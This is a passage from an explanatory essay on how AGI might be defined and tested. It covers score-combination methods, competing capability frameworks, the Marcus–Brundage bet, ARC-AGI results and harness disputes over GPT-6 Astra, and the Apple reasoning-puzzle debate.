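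It also matters how one combines the scores. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how far a model is from the human average on each task (this is Dan Altman, of Google DeepMind). Their formula is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap very high and very low values so that one extreme result can't dominate. As an illustration, they compare two Google models on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles.

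| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | +0.49 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | +1.38 | +0.47 |

If AGI required only the human average, which is zero on this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass on its average score and fail on its lowest. Gemini 3 Pro would pass on both, but it would fail on its lowest score if someone added a task that it did badly. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice tends to go with their overall view of what AI can do.

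Morris and colleagues would keep the term and define it by the minimum level a system reaches across all its abilities. That definition is consistent, but they also say that a very uneven system could transform society long before its weakest abilities were good enough for it to count as AGI. If so, that minimum would be a poor warning of the effects people want to anticipate.

Weak spots can also limit an otherwise excellent system. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (2025), Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. It did about twelve years' worth of work in two days, more accurately than the human reviewers. But it couldn't email the scientists behind the original studies to ask for unpublished data, so the job still needed a person. When developers fix a weakness like that, a whole kind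 of work can suddenly become possible. Mollick therefore advises people to watch the bottlenecks, which differ from job to job.

### Reasons to keep it

Max Tegmark thinks companies benefit when the term "AGI" goes out of use. After Altman dismissed the term in the summer of 2025, Tegmark told Goldman that this was "like a cocaine salesman saying that it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug". He said it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI privately with their investors. Hanna and Bender make almost the opposite charge, that companies avoid regulation by promising AGI. Both could be right, because a company can use the promise of AGI to ask for favours and the term's vagueness to resist new rules.

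Tegmark has good reason to be suspicious, since OpenAI never gave up AGI as its mission. But his comparison doesn't show that regulators need the term. Governments control cocaine by naming the substance, without having to agree on what a drug is, and they could regulate particular AI abilities in the same way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about AGI without relying on the term when he told Goldman that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous and demands real seriousness".

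A better reason to keep the term is that people can prepare for something without knowing exactly when it begins. In an exchange that the blogger Milan posted in 2025, Andrew Conner imagines people in the nineteenth century looking forward to an "artificial general machine". Machines became far better than people at digging holes and about as good at washing dishes, while people still do most of the work of making clothes. Conner thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook humans at mechanical tasks, but he thinks it makes sense to plan for AI that is better than nearly everyone at nearly everything, even though "we may not even notice the day it is true".

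The term AGI could work like the term adulthood, as a rough description of what to prepare for, with narrower tests for laws and contracts. Nobody becomes an adult on a particular day, but parents and schools spend years preparing children for adulthood. Where a decision needs a sharp line, the law sets an age, often a different one for driving, voting and buying alcohol.

Most of the objections don't apply to that use of the word. Companies could stop declaring their own systems AGI, and researchers and salespeople could say which definition they mean and what would count as failing it. Jaggedness is a more serious problem because it would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. An employer or regulator who learned that a system had passed would still not know what it would do badly. Together, jaggedness and slow adoption make a strong case against treating AGI as a signal that the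 large effects are beginning.

Dropping the term might not make the debate clearer, though. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Altman also prefers the term "superintelligence", which is no easier to define than AGI and implies greater capability.

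## Can a definition settle the question?

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to define AGI so precisely that two people testing the same model would have to reach the same verdict. Their definitions are more careful than any the company heads have offered, but they conflict, partly because they list different abilities and combine the scores in different ways.

### Levels instead of a threshold

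Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early attempt at a definition in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They placed systems on a grid of ability ("performance") and breadth ("generality"). They gave autonomy its own levels, whereas OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. They modeled their approach on the scale for self-driving cars, which gives people a common language for cars that can do only some of the driving.

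Morris and colleagues rated the large models of the time as "emerging AGI", according to *AGI Defined*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. With a label like that, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could have agreed with many of their critics in 2023. But a rating has to be based on tests, and the grid alone doesn't provide them.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does say what to test. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The paper has 33 authors, including Gary Marcus, Max Tegmark and Eric Schmidt, who hold very different views about AI.

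Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many kinds of test and looked for results that tend to rise and fall together. For example, someone who does well on one memory test usually does well on others, so the theory treats memory as a broad ability with several narrower ones beneath it. They adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each a tenth of the total score.

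| Ability | What the tests include | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; the net force on an object moving at constant velocity | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage; clear prose; spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback; planning; inferring what someone else believes | 0 | 7 |
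| Working memory | Updating a list of digits through a series of operations; questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retelling a story later; applying a user's corrections without a reminder | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing many ideas quickly; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong with a picture; generating images | 0 | 4 |
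| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time; reading speed; moving a pointer accurately | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (percent)** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 19 of those points coming from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. Its zero for memory storage reflects the lack of continual learning that Hassabis and Patel complain about.

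Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than publish a fixed set of questions. Anyone can put these tasks to a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of a fixed set stops developers from training a model on the exam, but it also means that two honest assessors could choose questions of different difficulty and report different scores.

The list of abilities is also open to challenge. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that an older version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and control of movement. They did so because they want to measure a mind and not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability,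 because bodies are so central to human thought. A model without a body that reasoned perfectly could score 100 percent under the first scheme but no more than 50 percent under the second.

A deeper problem with borrowing the theory is that its broad abilities are patterns in how people differ from one another, and nobody has shown that models' abilities group in the same way. A model might retell a story after a delay and still forget a user's corrections, even though both tasks come under memory storage.

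### What one zero is worth

The total of 57 percent is an arithmetic mean. With s₁ to s₁₀ standing for the ten scores, each out of 100, there are at least two ways to combine them:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

Suppose a model scores 100 percent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90 percent, but its geometric mean is zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together. The model can therefore seem close to AGI or far from it, depending on which average is used.

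In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability should hold back the whole. Engineers find the same in machines, where the worst component often limits the rest.

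This is a good objection to reading 57 percent as "more than halfway to AGI", but it doesn't affect the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues call a model AGI only if it scores 100 percent. No ability can earn more than full marks, so under both means a model can average 100 only by scoring 100 on every ability. The choice of mean changes how close a model seems to AGI. It would also affect whether a model counts as AGI if someone lowered the pass mark to, say, 90.

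The geometric mean has a different fault, because a small change in a score near zero can change the mean greatly. In the next table, only GPT-5's score for memory storage changes, while its other nine scores remain as published.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 39 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 |

If GPT-5 had scored 1 percent on memory instead of 0, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 39 percent. Raising the memory score from 1 to 30 percent, a much larger improvement in practice, would add only another 15 points.

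Fourati tries to avoid picking a single mean by using a whole family of them:

mean of order p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls towards zero it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is even stricter. Fourati averages the results for every p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent. Several of these means don't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. Replacing them with 1 percent instead would raise GPT-5's score to about 36 percent. Fourati also points out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's score on a difficult set of puzzles, but percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

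The weights affect the score less than the choice of mean does. GPT-5's arithmetic mean would be 66 percent if knowledge, reading and mathematics counted double, and 50 percent if the three kinds of memory did instead. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is reasonable, but psychologists have not shown that "speed", which includes reaction times, should count exactly as much as reasoning.

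*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) fairly argues that basing a definition on an established theory makes it more stable, because the definition's supporters can't rewrite the theory when they dislike a verdict. But they still choose the weights, how to combine scores, how to adapt human tests to machines, and what kinds of memory a model may use. The paper recommends declaring these choices in advance.

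Even then, it isn't obvious how much a zero on one ability should lower the overall score. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His case counts against letting one zero cancel all the other scores if AGI is about intelligence, but it supports Fourati if AGI is about being able to do what people do.

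### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a scheme without a total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one does and doesn't know) and executive functions such as planning and resisting a wrong first impulse. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, each use several of these at once.

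This list and the 2025 one by Hendrycks and colleagues both have ten items, but they would lead to different assessments of the same model. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the score in the 2025 scheme but is not a separate faculty in this list. This list also separates learning from memory. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware, although Burnell and colleagues still want testers to report it.

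In their procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks, which an outside party checks, so that it can't have seen the answers. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, so a weakness in one stays visible however well the system does on the others.

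Kahn reads the paper as suggesting that AGI must at least match the median person on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say, more cautiously, that such a system would probably do well in many real situations. They would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system that beat 99 percent of people on every faculty.

Matching the median ten times is also much harder than it sounds. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all of them. Human abilities do tend to go together, so the true figure is higher, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 it would be only about one in eleven. Most people would therefore fail a test that sounds like a description of an ordinary person. This is probably the right standard for someone who wants a machine that could replace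 almost anyone, but it is too strict for Legg's older definition, an agent that can do what people typically can. (Legg is one of the paper's authors.)

The main trouble is that the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three imaginary systems and say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for help filling them.

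### Eight tasks out of ten

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage instead listed ten tasks for AI in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
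| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The first three tasks in the last row allow little or no human involvement. For the fourth, the two men later suggested a test in which the system must get 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics all right. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible at a reasonable cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The system can be adjusted for different tasks, but ten separate systems won't count.

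A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the last four. Even if one of those was the proofs, the other would have to be a prizewinning book, a prizewinning screenplay or a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, so hardly anyone alive could pass. The list mixes easier and harder tasks because Marcus took them from two earlier essays, one about AGI and one about matching leading humans.

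Both men agree that eight successes on the list would be strong evidence of generality. Neither says that getting only seven would show a lack of generality, and it wouldn't, so the list is a poor way to show that AGI hasn't arrived.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes roughly this complaint about Marcus. He had helped write a definition based on a well-educated adult, but after Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus pointed to a list that includes Nobel-calibre science. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, says that Astra meets the definition the firm published in August 2025. But Astra has reached only the first of Forrester's four stages. Software at that stage must carry out linked tasks over several days, notice gaps in its knowledge and correct itself, but it need only work well "within a specific domain under close supervision". One domain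 is a low standard for something called "general", so Forrester has also changed what counts as AGI, by making it easier to reach.

### GPT-6 Astra under each test

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, reviewed the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that nobody had evaluated Astra on several abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. The verdicts below are based on that review and on the definitions themselves.

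| Test | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Judges can't tell it from a person in conversation | Not measured; GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version |
| Levels of AGI | No single threshold | At least "emerging"; no higher level established |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten abilities | Not measured; memory storage is the likeliest failure |
| Burnell and colleagues, as Kahn reads them | The human median on all ten faculties | Not measured; several of the tests don't exist |
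| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Not met as far as Marcus knew in September; no ruling by the judges |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Not measured directly |

"Not measured" comes up so often because the companies choose which scores to publish. OpenAI reported Astra's results in mathematics, programming and computer use, areas where it does well or is improving fast. It had less reason to test whether the model remembers a story a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The test that Huang accepted in March hasn't produced a result either. A stock analyst told Fortune that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that until somebody sees one "it's a hypothetical".

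The Turing test is the easiest gap to fill, but filling it would be the least useful because a model could pass by being charming in a five-minute conversation. At the start of 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a replacement in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the original can't reliably detect AGI.

Astra's score under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues can be roughly estimated by assuming that it earns full marks on everything except memory storage. That is generous, since GPT-5 scored 40 percent or less on four other abilities. On this assumption, Astra would score 90 and not be AGI if the notes it keeps don't count as memory. If they do count and work well enough, it could score 100.

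The two psychological schemes disagree on this point. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test a system's underlying ability and are wary of tasks that it could solve by "compensatory strategies", which seems to describe keeping notes. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and to ask only how well it keeps track of information over time. They recognize that looking up a historical event on the internet tests a model's ability to search rather than its memory. But notes that a model wrote itself, about things that happened to it, are more like a diary than a search engine. If Astra had a good enough diary, it might behave the same way in both tests but pass DeepMind's memory test and fail the other one.

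Marcus and Brundage's tasks are the hardest to judge, because there is new evidence since Marcus said that no AI had done any of them. Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer actions than the typical person on most levels, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones. It also converted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, into a form that a computer can check. This is a strong sign that AI can do the last task, but it is only one success, and the task requires 20 out of 20.

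Discovery is harder to judge. A more powerful internal model at OpenAI found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised it. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one model with the work of several. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's Claude also helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Few people would deny that this meets the Nobel standard, but it was not Astra's work. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies, so the judges would have to decide how much help "little or no human involvement" allows.

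### Which disagreements are about words

A dispute is about words if both sides could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about what to call it. Much of the argument over Astra is like this. Chen and colleagues say that models at the level of early 2026 have general intelligence, while a few months earlier Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 little more than half marks. They could still agree on every test result. Chen and colleagues allow gaps because every person has some, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on every ability. The disputes over whether a body matters, and whether to compare a model with a typical adult, a well-educated one or a Nobel prizewinner, are also about words.

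No experiment can settle those questions, but each side can say which choice it has made. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. He may be right, but a set of tests would be enough if people agreed beforehand how to combine the results.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition, because the two sides expect models to behave differently. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published on Marcus's Substack, argues that success on many benchmarks isn't enough, because real-world evidence suggests that models still lack "flexibility, generality, and reliability". Brockman expects that a system that can use any program and keep notes will adapt to whatever its user needs. If he is right, a model that does well on published tests should do nearly as well at jobs its developers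 never saw, and improve at them over the months. If Marcus is right, it should fail often and in ways that its scores didn't predict.

Memory is the one case where testers could easily separate the two kinds of disagreement. They could run Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tasks on Astra twice, once with its notes and once without. If Astra scored low both times, that would mean the notes don't work, a fact about Astra that Brockman would have to accept. If it scored high with notes and low without them, the two sides would be left arguing only about whether notes count as memory.

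## Can models solve unfamiliar problems?

Brockman and Marcus disagree about how models will perform on work their developers never saw. One way to test this is to give models problems whose answers can't be in their training data. François Chollet has been making such puzzles since 2019, when he was a researcher at Google. The best models failed nearly all of them for years, but by the autumn of 2026 they could solve almost every one and had helped settle famous open questions in mathematics.

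### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at individual tasks. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because people have to learn chess from scratch, which takes general ability. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' knowledge or from millions of practice games. With enough of either, developers can give a program as much skill at one task as they like without making it better at another.

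Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its averaging and weighting terms, his formula is roughly

intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are what the system knew before it started learning, and experience is what it encountered while learning. If two people with the same knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after fifty, the first has shown more intelligence. A program that needed a billion games gets a low score however well it plays. By this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree and is always relative to some range of tasks. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for life on the savanna and can also swim lakes and climb Everest,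 but would be useless on Venus.

The same paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids made of coloured squares, an input and its matching output. The solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, with every square right. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only ideas that people seem to be born with, such as the idea that objects persist and can block one another.

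In one of Chollet's sample puzzles, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In a simplified version on a ten-by-ten grid, the input has three green squares climbing from the bottom left corner, at row 10, column 1; row 9, column 2; and row 8, column 3. A red wall fills column 6. In the output, the green line continues to row 6, column 5, where it meets the wall, and then climbs back to the left until it reaches the edge in row 2. This example fits a rule that lines turn after five squares, but the second example rules that out, because its wall is in column 8 and the line turns after seven. Both examples fit a rule that lines always turn left, but in the third the wall lies across row 3, and the line keeps going right and turns downwards. All three fit the rule that green bounces off red. The test grid might have two walls, although each example has only one.

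### Three sets of puzzles

On the first ARC set, now called ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's models improved from 0 percent in 2020 to only 5 percent in 2024, although they had become vastly larger. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 percent on unpublished puzzles from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. It scored 87.5 percent when allowed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost of the higher score at about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet still called it a genuine breakthrough. In his view, earlier models could only retrieve and apply stored patterns, whereas o3 could combine them into a new procedure for a new task. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles.

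The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which Tyler Cowen called AGI, was a different model and used less computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53 percent on the first set and 2.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025 in which several rules interact or a rule changes with the context. "Easy for humans" needs qualifying, because although ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle in the new set, the average person in its tests scored 60 percent. That is still far above o3's score, and the gap is better evidence against calling o3 AGI than the sums it got wrong.

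The gap lasted about a year. By December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 percent, and a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54 percent, according to ARC Prize (2025). By July 2026, the best models scored above 90 percent.

ARC Prize suspected that some of this came from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on its third test, describes how a developer could do it. A model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, perhaps millions of times. As evidence of such practice, the report notes that ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Chollet told Fast Company, in remarks that forum users reposted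 in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, that he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2.

The colour code shows that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising because many are public, but it doesn't show how much they helped. Still, Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good test should be impossible to practise for, and by 2026 his first two ARC sets no longer met that standard.

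ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. There are no instructions, and the player isn't even told what counts as winning. ARC Prize keeps most of the games private and makes them deliberately unlike the public ones. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

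level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed, and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Credit for using fewer actions than the human is capped. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The next generation did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent, and about two weeks later Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the result to stronger logical reasoning, which let Opus 5 explore and plan more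 independently. Astra followed six weeks after Opus 5.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another. The games were the same, but the harnesses differed in how much Astra could remember between moves.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes and discards its private reasoning after each move. The second harness, the "Provider Adapter", keeps that reasoning and replaces the game record with a summary when the record grows too long.

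OpenAI had asked for this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and that the harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When Sol's reasoning was kept and old material was summarised, as in OpenAI's own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize first responded that a standard setup without any one company's features keeps the comparison fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both scores.

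ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it tried one that Duke University researchers had built while looking at a few of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. The help was specific to certain games, so the researchers deserve part of the credit for the 97.1 percent. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. Nobody would test how well a person can learn a game by erasing all but a few lines of their thinking after each move, so 99.9 percent seems the fairer measure of what Astra can work out. The standard score is still useful for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions too.

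Astra's score of 62.7 percent reflects both how many levels it finished and how efficiently it played, so it is not the share of games it solved. A model would score about the same if it finished every level but took 26 percent more actions than people, or if it matched people on most levels and got stuck on the rest. Astra's result is probably closer to the second case, because ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

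The two scores also bear on Brockman's view that notes can substitute for memory. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6 percent with its reasoning preserved and 62.7 percent with its notes alone. So its notes, which ARC Prize praised for their precision, omitted much of what it had worked out. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, but only 35.2 percent in the standard harness. This suggests a good record of the game mattered more than long thought about each move.

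In the 98.6 percent run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which are the easier ones. If that is right, Astra outscored the average tester in either harness. But the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

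In a third setup, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat and one to predict the patrols' movements, then checked the predictions against what it saw. Astra had built its own harness, which weakens the objection that a harness's generality comes from engineers.

### Later models, and what ARC Prize concluded

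Other developers caught up within weeks. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for o3's. From September on, the last column probably reflects use of the Provider Adapter or something similar, since Astra's figure matches its run with that adapter.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53 | 2.9 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
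| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have almost the same score on ARC-AGI-2, but one scores 72 percent on the games and the other under 3 percent. Different harnesses may explain part of this gap. The rest is what Mitchell and Marcus would predict, since a high score on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle was a very poor guide to performance on another kind from the same designers. The gap also fits Chollet's suspicion that developers trained their models for the older puzzles.

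Chollet expected developers to train for the games as well, at greater expense, but ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't settle whether they did. Keeping the games private prevents models from memorising solutions, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train on those. One small piece of outside evidence concerns *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after Sol's training data ends. OpenAI's article links to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which Sol beats one of the game's randomised daily challenges. That is encouraging, but the game is a sequel, and plenty of writing about the original was available for training.

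ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. These September statements are consistent with the foundation's earlier ones. It had said at the launch in March that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and Chollet had said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards it, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. However, ARC Prize was wrong to expect that efficiency in actions would remain a dividing line between people and AI.

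The reasons for holding back are fairly good. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Counting actions also covers only part of Chollet's own formula, because it measures the experience a model gains during a game but not the knowledge it brings. Astra brings vastly more knowledge than any person, and in 2019 Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. A model that needs half as many moves as people after training on much of the internet is very capable, but it may not be an efficient learner.

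Chollet proposed a different criterion in 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single test can show that, but a series of tests gives some evidence. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. If ARC Prize's next set is also easy for people and AI solves it within a few weeks, his criterion will be close to met, at least for puzzles on a screen.

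### When a failure is partly the test's fault

An earlier dispute, in June 2025, resembled the one over harnesses. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A river crossing puzzle had rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involved jumping checkers past each other and rearranging stacked blocks.

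Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easiest versions of the puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes. Beyond a certain size, both kinds got almost no answers right. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, though they had room to reason more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

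Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author, raised two problems with the test. First, a tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs, so a full list of moves for the larger towers would exceed the models' output limits. Models did well when asked instead for a short program that would print the moves. Second, the test counted models as failing some river crossings that had no solution, which is the case with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three.

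The second complaint is correct. The first explains the failures on the largest towers but not the whole collapse, since a 1,023-move solution would fit within the limit. Small slips are a better explanation for failures at that length. A model that gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting all 1,023 right. People working with a pencil would struggle too. The result would then be about sustaining accuracy over many moves, and writing a program is the sensible way to avoid that problem.

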